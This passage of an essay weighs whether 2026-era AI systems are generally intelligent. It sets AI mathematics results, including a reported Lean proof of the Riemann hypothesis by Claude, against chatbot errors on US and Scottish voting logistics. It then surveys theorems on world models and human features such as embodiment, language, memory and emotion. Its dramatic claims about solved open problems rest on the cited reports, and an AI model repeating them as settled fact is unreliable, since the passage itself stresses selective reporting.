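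The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. This check can't establish that the statement at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that separately. Levi reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, a Russian newspaper column, that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative have full confidence in the code. Claude can't have found the proof in a stored table, because no one had proved the hypothesis before. The result also seems to belong in the top tier of evidence described by Chen and colleagues, who did not claim in February that any model had reached that tier.

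A single success may owe much to luck or to one mathematician's guidance, so a count of many results is more informative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In six months of 2026, AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

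AI does not seem to be mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a fast machine can search for them by trying a great many cases. One shape that breaks a statement about all shapes is enough to disprove it, whereas a proof must cover every possible shape. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share, 78 of 372, in a large release of results from OpenAI, though the two counts probably overlap.

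OpenAI published those results on 6 October. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single model produced them, mostly from a single standard prompt, using an average of about three hours of computing per solution. The results covered number theory, geometry, probability and logic. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in two of the solutions (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). The technique comes from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods, and replaces one kind of geometric space with another. Sauer had used it in unexpected places, but the model applied it to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart".

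Citing Terence Tao and other mathematicians, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI proofs as mostly fast searches through combinations of existing techniques. Sauer's example does combine existing techniques, but Sauer says that mathematicians too have only a few tricks, which they reuse, and recognising that an old trick fits a distant problem is a clear case of transfer. Still, all these problems are in mathematics, where the goal is exact, everything can be written down and software can often check the answer.

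### Mistakes about polling days

In the same months, chatbots gave people wrong information about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven popular chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones when asked how to vote in Michigan's fourth congressional district.

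Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used an interface meant for programmers. The researchers said they had compared it with the ordinary website and got similar results. Tests in other countries also produced poor results. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that the research group Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of answers from five AI services during Scotland's 2026 election, including wrong election dates and invented candidates.

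The same kind of system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and get a deadline wrong. This seems absurd, but people judge the two tasks by very different standards. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and Leech and colleagues note that it claimed results on 372, or roughly 9%. Only 63% of those were full solutions, and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Mathematicians were still astonished, because a success in research is valuable however many attempts fail. A chatbot that answers voters' questions, by contrast, is a hazard even if it is right 90% of the time.

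Lean rejects a faulty proof before anyone relies on it, and the model can try again, but no such check catches a wrong deadline before the voter reads it. Registration rules also vary from state to state and change over time, so a chatbot needs to find a current source and judge whether to trust it. Digital Trends describes a BBC journalist who spent about 20 minutes writing a fake blog post that declared him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating parts of it, but Claude was not.

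These differences help explain the contrast, but they don't excuse the errors. A person unsure of a deadline could say so or check the state's website, and so could a chatbot with internet access. The weakness is consistent with the news-source experiment, in which models were more confident than their evidence justified. It could prevent models from achieving many goals, since most everyday problems don't come with a program that checks the answer.

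### What real use adds to tests

Real use can include tasks that no tester planned. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned 1808 sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William. Many people travelled that route, so it did little to identify the artist. The model named a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal in a 2014 doctoral thesis. Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the journal's descriptions. Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man without finding the journal. OpenAI and Anthropic are very unlikely to have trained a model for this task.

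Projects outside the laboratory can also last much longer than most tests. OpenAI's model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A system that slowly loses track of its goal could do well in a one-hour exam, but not on a project that long. Practical work also involves obstacles that a test designer would have removed, such as missing documents, misleading websites and badly worded questions.

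The amateur project Left to Solve shows what can happen when a problem is stated incorrectly. People lent it their AI agents over a weekend in November 2026, and it soon reported 2,616 solved problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some of the agents had proved the wrong thing because whoever translated the problem into Lean had made a mistake. Their proofs of the statements they were given were valid, but a mathematician might have noticed that the problem was suspiciously easy.

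But reports from use are heavily selected. We hear about the sketchbook because the answer was right, just as we hear about the elephant that seemed to muffle its bell. OpenAI did not say which of the 4,000 problems its model had failed to solve, and Leech and colleagues found that it had published the prompts for only ten of the results. After an earlier release of ten solutions, an OpenAI researcher did say that the company had tried other major problems without success.

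It is often hard to separate the system's contribution from people's. Alpöge knew which simpler problem to aim for, and a worse guide might have got no useful result from Claude. Even choosing the question helps. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that after OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had settled an open question in algebra by proving that non-sofic groups exist, older models and models from other companies soon proved it too. Those models may already have had the ability, but nobody had asked them or persisted. A solution may also draw on undisclosed human work. One academic suggested that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution had drawn on his unpublished work, but the company denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

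People tend to credit "AI" with the combined achievements of several systems. The AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. An unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and different products answered the questions about voting. One system could prove theorems, a second find documents and a third drive a car without any of them being general. Likewise, an error by a free chatbot is weak evidence of what a company's best model can do.

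### General but unlike us, or many narrow skills

A general intelligence unlike ours would have an uneven record by human standards, with brilliant successes next to foolish mistakes. So would a large collection of narrow skills. Unevenness alone can't tell us which we are looking at, but the two should differ in other ways:

| What an observer could try | A general system unlike us | A set of narrow skills |
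|---|---|---|
| Give it a kind of task that nobody prepared it for | It makes some progress and improves with practice | It gets nowhere until developers train it for the task |
| Give it a task that needs several skills at once | It combines them without being told how | It can do each part but not connect them |
| Look for the causes of its failures | A few causes explain mistakes in many subjects | Each mistake needs its own explanation and its own repair |
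| Block its usual method | It finds another way | It stops, or repeats what it was doing |

Some of the evidence from 2026 fits the middle column. The sketchbook was an unprepared task that required reading images, knowing history and searching an archive. The use of Sauer's technique on two distant problems is hard to explain if a model has a separate skill for each branch of mathematics. These examples support generality across a wide range of work with text and images. They don't show how the systems would perform in a kitchen or a forest, where hardly anyone has tested them.

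The voting errors could reflect a general weakness or a missing narrow skill, because we don't yet know what causes them. Researchers could give a chatbot the state's official page and ask for the deadline again. If it then answered correctly, the fault would be in how it finds and judges sources, and we should expect similar mistakes about train times and shop opening hours. If it still got the deadline wrong, and made such mistakes only on questions about elections, that would look more like a missing narrow skill. In the American test, accuracy depended more on which chatbot people used than on which question they asked. This weakly suggests that the cause lies in how each product handles questions in general.

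A better record would follow one fixed system over many unrelated tasks. People outside the company that built it would choose the tasks, publish the list in advance, and report every attempt along with any human help. OpenAI's 4,000 problems come fairly close to this for mathematics. If OpenAI released the failures, researchers could measure how general the model's ability is within mathematics. The model might have missed many easy problems while solving famous ones, which would make its ability patchier than the list of successes suggests.

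## Which human features general intelligence requires

Even if a system succeeded at a very wide range of tasks, some people would deny that it was generally intelligent, because it had no body, no feelings or no memory of last week. They would be right only if general intelligence required the missing feature. Since general intelligence comes in degrees, a feature may be required only above a certain level.

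### Four ways to decide

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that general intelligence requires a particular feature. They define a range of tasks and show that no agent without the feature could do well at them. The proof applies even to minds that nobody has built or met, provided its assumptions about the tasks and the agent hold. This method only works for features that someone has defined exactly.

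A counterexample would also settle the matter. Finding a general intelligence without language, for instance, would show that language is not necessary. But we would first have to recognise the counterexample as generally intelligent. If our test consists of typed questions, a mind without language will fail it however able it is, and we will conclude by circular reasoning that every general intelligence we know of has language. Similarly, Robert French's islanders could never learn from a helicopter that flight doesn't require feathers, because helicopters failed their test for flight.

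Testers can partly avoid this circularity by choosing tasks that do not depend on the disputed feature. They can also study people who have lost it, for instance after a stroke. A person without language who still plays chess and runs a household is a persuasive counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires language, because we have plenty of other evidence that people are intelligent. But such people still have all but one or two human features.

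Another approach is to check whether the feature evolved independently in separate lineages, as flexible problem solving did in crows, apes and octopuses. A feature that evolves repeatedly is probably useful. But all these animals also eat and grow old, and nobody thinks a mind requires either. Evolution produces minds only in living bodies, so studying animals alone can't separate the features intelligence requires from those life on Earth requires. AI models that converge on similar representations are not independent evidence, since they all learned from human data.

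Finally, researchers can remove the feature from a system and see what is lost. This shows only what that system depends on. A plucked seagull can't fly, but helicopters fly without feathers. Brain injuries also seldom remove just one ability, and an adult who loses one keeps whatever it had helped to develop during childhood.

### The theorems on world models

The best derivation so far of a feature that general intelligence requires concerns world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a world model, because "the world is its own best model" and a robot can look again. The 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system proves very little, although it seems to contradict Brooks. A controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy it.

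Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something much stronger. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
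- The agent sees the whole state, and it does not choose at random.

A goal is a series of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest series. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

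The theorem is about an agent that keeps to a failure rate of δ on all goals up to depth *n*. Someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can estimate the probability *P* of every transition, with an error of at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability is 70%, the error for a perfect agent is at most about 9 percentage points at depth 51 and 1 point at depth 5,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 5,001 is still at most about 3 points. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs accurate information about the environment to reach distant goals.

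### How to read the model off an agent's choices

In a made-up example, a door button works 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this offers a robot two goals, both of which involve pressing the button ten times. The robot achieves the first goal if the door opens at most *r* times, and the second if it opens more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to one of them. The observer then repeats the offer with different values of *r*:

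| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A perfect robot switches from the second goal to the first when *r* reaches 7. It would switch there only if the button worked between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about one percentage point. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every action in every state.

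An agent that cares only about the next moment doesn't need such a model. To choose between two buttons that might open a door, it has to know which one is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, so the result does not seem to depend on success at every goal.

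*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had earlier proved a similar result about changes in the environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the changed environment. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep judging patients' risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The proof works out what causes what by mixing different changes in varying proportions and finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches.

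This theorem applies only to agents that can cope with a very large set of changes, and only to decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. Adapting to changes takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in a stable world. If a dial and a warning light always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing whether one controls the other, but it needs to know this if somebody disconnects the dial.

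### What the theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues point out that they have proved only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table like Ned Block's, listing the best action for every goal and history, would also pass their test. An observer could work out the probabilities from the table even if the machine never predicted anything. If an agent small enough to exist succeeds widely, it probably does use an internal model, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

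Real agents also can't see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. Oddly, the extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, which may achieve a goal without being able to tell. After its first choice, the agent in the proof can move at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less. The extension is therefore weaker support for world models in real agents than its title suggests.

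No real agent is good at everything, either. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that considers only its current state and goal can't keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper, because small weaknesses compound. If an agent's chance of success at each step is 99% of the best possible, its chance of completing 100 such steps in a row is only about 37% of the best possible. Lu and colleagues therefore expect an agent to have accurate knowledge only of the parts of the world where it performs well. An agent that shops online must know what happens when it logs in, but can be quite wrong about pages it never uses. Their method for certifying this knowledge compares it with the true probabilities, so it can't be used in a world where nobody has measured them.

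An agent with only one purpose needs even less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that the best strategy for a single reward does not contain full information about the environment.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires good average performance instead of success at every goal, and derives that agents also need memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that remembers how it got there can choose the correct direction 90% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same in both corridors must behave the same way in both, so it will choose correctly only half the time if the corridors are equally common.

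Nayebi stresses that such a result depends on the tasks. If the exit were always on the left, the agent would not need to remember anything. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines which features are necessary. This also limits the argument from convergence. Nayebi proves that two agents must draw the same distinctions if they do almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember nothing they don't need, but this need not hold for agents with different tasks.

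General intelligence by definition involves many kinds of goal, so dependence on the tasks does not seriously weaken the case that it requires world models. A general intelligence needs some predictive information about its environment, but that information may be patchy, and the theorems do not establish what form it must take.

### A body

Pothos and Widdows consider embodiment essential to humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. Csaky argues that capable agents have to develop in physical reality, not in a computer sandbox, because an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, understand and affect.

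Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner objects at Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body. Conner thinks people really demand a body because a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it.

That demand is reasonable, but a system can meet it without limbs. A programming agent gets feedback from error messages, and a theorem prover gets it from the software that checks its proofs. In the theorems on world models, the states could be web pages or rooms, and the actions could be clicks or footsteps. Some feedback seems necessary, because an agent that receives no information about an unfamiliar environment can only guess what to do there.

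A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that acting also matters for learning. They raised kittens in pairs. One walked around while the other rode in a basket that copied its movements, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that rode later failed to blink at approaching objects or avoid a steep drop, though they recovered after a couple of days of free movement. Language models learned about the physical world from people who had bodies, so they don't show that such experience is unnecessary. We don't know whether a mind could learn as much if no one had ever touched anything.

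A system that can't move objects will fail at goals that require moving them, so adding a robot arm may make it more general. Nothing suggests the arm must resemble a human one.

### Language

The best case that general intelligence requires language is that language lets people achieve more together. Pothos and Widdows argue that language, especially in writing, makes possible huge communities of knowledge, in which each person relies on discoveries they could never have made alone. They find that animals make tools and innovate but do not do science.

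Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed evidence in *Nature* in 2024 suggesting that individuals can reason without language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what another person believes. In one study, three men could not use word order to tell who had done what to whom, but they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. Brain scans of healthy people also show little activity in the language areas during many kinds of reasoning.

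People with aphasia who can still reason had used language for decades before their strokes, and language may have helped them develop the abilities they kept. Babies and crows solve some problems without language, but far fewer than human adults do. Aphasia therefore shows that reasoning can continue after language is lost, but not that all of it could have developed without language.

Language models depend on language, but this doesn't show that general intelligence requires it. Communities use language to pass on knowledge, which engineers can also do by copying a trained network. It is not known whether a mind that could learn nothing from others could become as general as an educated adult, but it would probably need much longer than a human lifetime.

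### Goals of one's own

Some definitions of general intelligence require autonomy. Burnell and colleagues recount that Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited. That book described systems with "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve new problems. Including autonomy in a definition is not evidence that a system without it would solve fewer problems.

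Csaky gives a more substantial reason. An agent that rewards itself whenever its predictions improve will look for patterns it is just becoming able to understand. It will ignore random digits, which it can never learn to predict, and a clock it already understands. It would keep extending its abilities without instructions. This is a plausible way to produce a general intelligence, but so far it is a plan for experiments.

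General intelligence is an ability to reach goals, whoever sets them. An employee who works only on the boss's projects may be just as intelligent as someone who starts a company. The agents in the theorems on world models also receive their goals from outside, and they still need a model of their environment.

A general intelligence must be able to work out how to do the parts of a task that its instructions don't cover, though it need not do so by setting itself subgoals as people do. For example, an employee asked to find out why sales fell must decide which records to check, and change the plan if those records are missing.

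### Learning that lasts after training

AI models in late 2026 mostly keep the same weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, until their developers update them. Until then, Levi reports, they depend on search tools and databases for anything new. Several research teams have tried to change this.

- Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method in October that gives a model periods of "sleep". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model first moves new information from short-term memory into fresh, slowly changing weights. It then trains on examples that it generates by mixing knowledge from different subjects. A model that slept learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Google has not announced a product that uses the method.
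- Researchers at Georgia Tech invented news events for the years 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know about them. In their method, Synapse, one language model writes articles and questions about the events, and another trains on them. Levi reports that Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for another method. It was worse at exact figures, such as wind speeds, for which an ordinary database search worked better.
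- In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere had a model edit some of its own 27 billion weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started again from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate.

General intelligence doesn't seem to require remembering events as people do. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his score on intelligence tests did not fall. People have more than one form of lasting learning, and Molaison still got better at drawing a shape that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having practised. However, he could still use what he had learned before the surgery, and he needed other people's help to manage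 daily life.

Nayebi showed that some memory is necessary, but it can be kept outside the system, for example in a notebook or a database. A slime mould uses its trail of slime this way. Nobody has settled how far external memory can replace a lasting change in the system itself. Notes work well for facts but less obviously for skills, since few people could learn to ride a bicycle from their own notes. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent must do some learning during use wherever it can't learn an adequate model in advance. In a changing world, a system that couldn't keep any of that learning would gradually become less able.

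### Learning from few examples

Elisa Freschi pointed out that children learn language from far less data than models do. In the comments at Daily Nous, she suggests that a baby recognises patterns, whereas a model learns through the sheer amount of data. David Duffy accepts the difference in data but questions whether it makes the two processes fundamentally different. Joshua Harris thinks the difference in data is strong evidence that they are.

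This dispute is largely about how a system became intelligent. A system may need an enormous amount of data at first and then learn new tasks quickly. GPT-6 Astra's training, for example, was extremely inefficient by human standards, but its later learning of the ARC-AGI-3 games was not. Griffiths's explanation also suggests that general intelligence doesn't require learning efficiently from the start, since people need to do so mainly because their lives are short.

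Quick learning after training is harder to do without. Some environments allow few attempts, or only one. An animal trying to escape an unfamiliar predator can't practise a thousand times. An agent that always needed a thousand attempts would fail in every such environment, so it would be less general than one that needed ten. General intelligence therefore requires some ability to learn from limited experience, but how much is a matter of degree.

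### A small working memory

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. Pothos and Widdows cite high correlations between measures of working memory and reasoning. These correlations show that people with more working memory tend to reason better, so they give no reason to think a small working memory is useful.

The argument that general intelligence requires limited capacity comes from research on language learning. In 1988 Elissa Newport argued that children may learn grammar well because they can take in only small pieces of language at a time, and so have fewer possible patterns to consider. Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm this in 1993 with a small neural network that learned an artificial grammar only if its memory was restricted at first. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later trained similar networks and found that they did better without the early restriction. The limit may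 still help children, but it does not seem to be a general requirement for learning grammar.

Working memory keeps relevant information available while filtering out the rest. A larger memory can make this harder, just as a detail is harder to find in a longer document. A general intelligence needs a way to select what matters for the current task, but we have no good evidence that it must be limited to holding a few items.

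### Emotion

Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but felt very little. He could spend hours on trivial choices, and he lost his job and his savings. Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on emotional signals, which quickly mark some options as bad.

The injury may also have had other effects. In Damasio's laboratory, patients with similar damage kept choosing packs of cards that paid well at first but lost money later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad packs no longer began with large gains, and patients with this kind of damage then did as well as healthy people. They may have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, rather than lacking a feeling about it.

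Nayebi derives a need for a persistent state that resembles emotion in that it can influence many decisions at once. Suppose that a rustle in the bushes usually means food in spring and a predator in autumn. An agent that hears the rustle should approach in spring and flee in autumn, so its memory has to keep track of the season. Nayebi compares this kind of state to a mood but does not claim that it involves any feeling.

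A general intelligence has to adjust its priorities when conditions change, but it probably doesn't need human emotions to do it. A note that reads "autumn" would be enough to prompt the adjustment when the season changes, and nobody would call the note an emotion. Human emotions also do much more. Fear changes attention, memory and movement all at once, which may be a quick solution for an animal with little time to think. Jealousy seems to reflect our ancestors' particular social lives, and disgust the diseases they faced.

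### Consciousness

Pothos and Widdows include self-awareness among the ingredients of general intelligence and name an apparent lack of awareness as one of chatbots' two remaining limitations. Self-awareness can mean knowledge of one's own thinking, which Burnell and colleagues list as a testable faculty. A commenter at Daily Nous says that philosophy professors can tell roughly where their own answers may be weak, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. A system that knows when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help or check its answer.

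It is unclear whether general intelligence requires consciousness in the sense of subjective experience. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can point to objects there far more accurately than chance, though usually only when an experimenter asks them to guess. One interpretation is that experience makes information available for any purpose, which a general intelligence would seem to need. But the injury also damages vision itself, so we can't tell whether the missing experience is why they need prompting. General intelligence may instead depend on information reaching every part of the system, with or without experience.

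None of the four ways works well for consciousness. The derivations are about what agents do, and Nayebi explicitly makes no claim about consciousness. We would have to know that an intelligent system was not conscious to use it as a counterexample, and which animals are conscious to argue from separate lineages. No one can remove a person's experience without removing anything else. Researchers would first need a test for consciousness that did not rely on intelligent behaviour.

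### Verdicts on the candidates

| Candidate | Kind of evidence | Human form | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Derivation | An explicit model used for planning: undecided | Predictive information about the environment: necessary |
| Body | Removal (kittens), software agents | A human-like body: incidental | Feedback from an environment: necessary |
| Language | Removal (aphasia), babies and animals | Language while reasoning: incidental | Learning from others: undecided |
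| Goals of one's own | Definition, derivations with assigned goals | Choosing one's own final goals: incidental | Working out what to do when instructions run out: necessary |
| Learning that lasts | Removal (amnesia), derivation | Recollection of past events: incidental | Memory within a task: necessary; lasting change in the system itself: undecided |
| Learning from few examples | Comparison of children and AI | Economical early learning: incidental | Learning a new task from limited experience: necessary |
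| Small working memory | Correlations in people, experiments on networks | Small capacity: incidental | Selecting what matters now: necessary |
| Emotion | Removal (brain injury), derivation | Human emotions: probably incidental | Adjusting priorities to conditions: necessary |
| Consciousness | Removal (blindness after brain injury), hard to interpret | Subjective experience: undecided | Knowing when one may be wrong: undecided |
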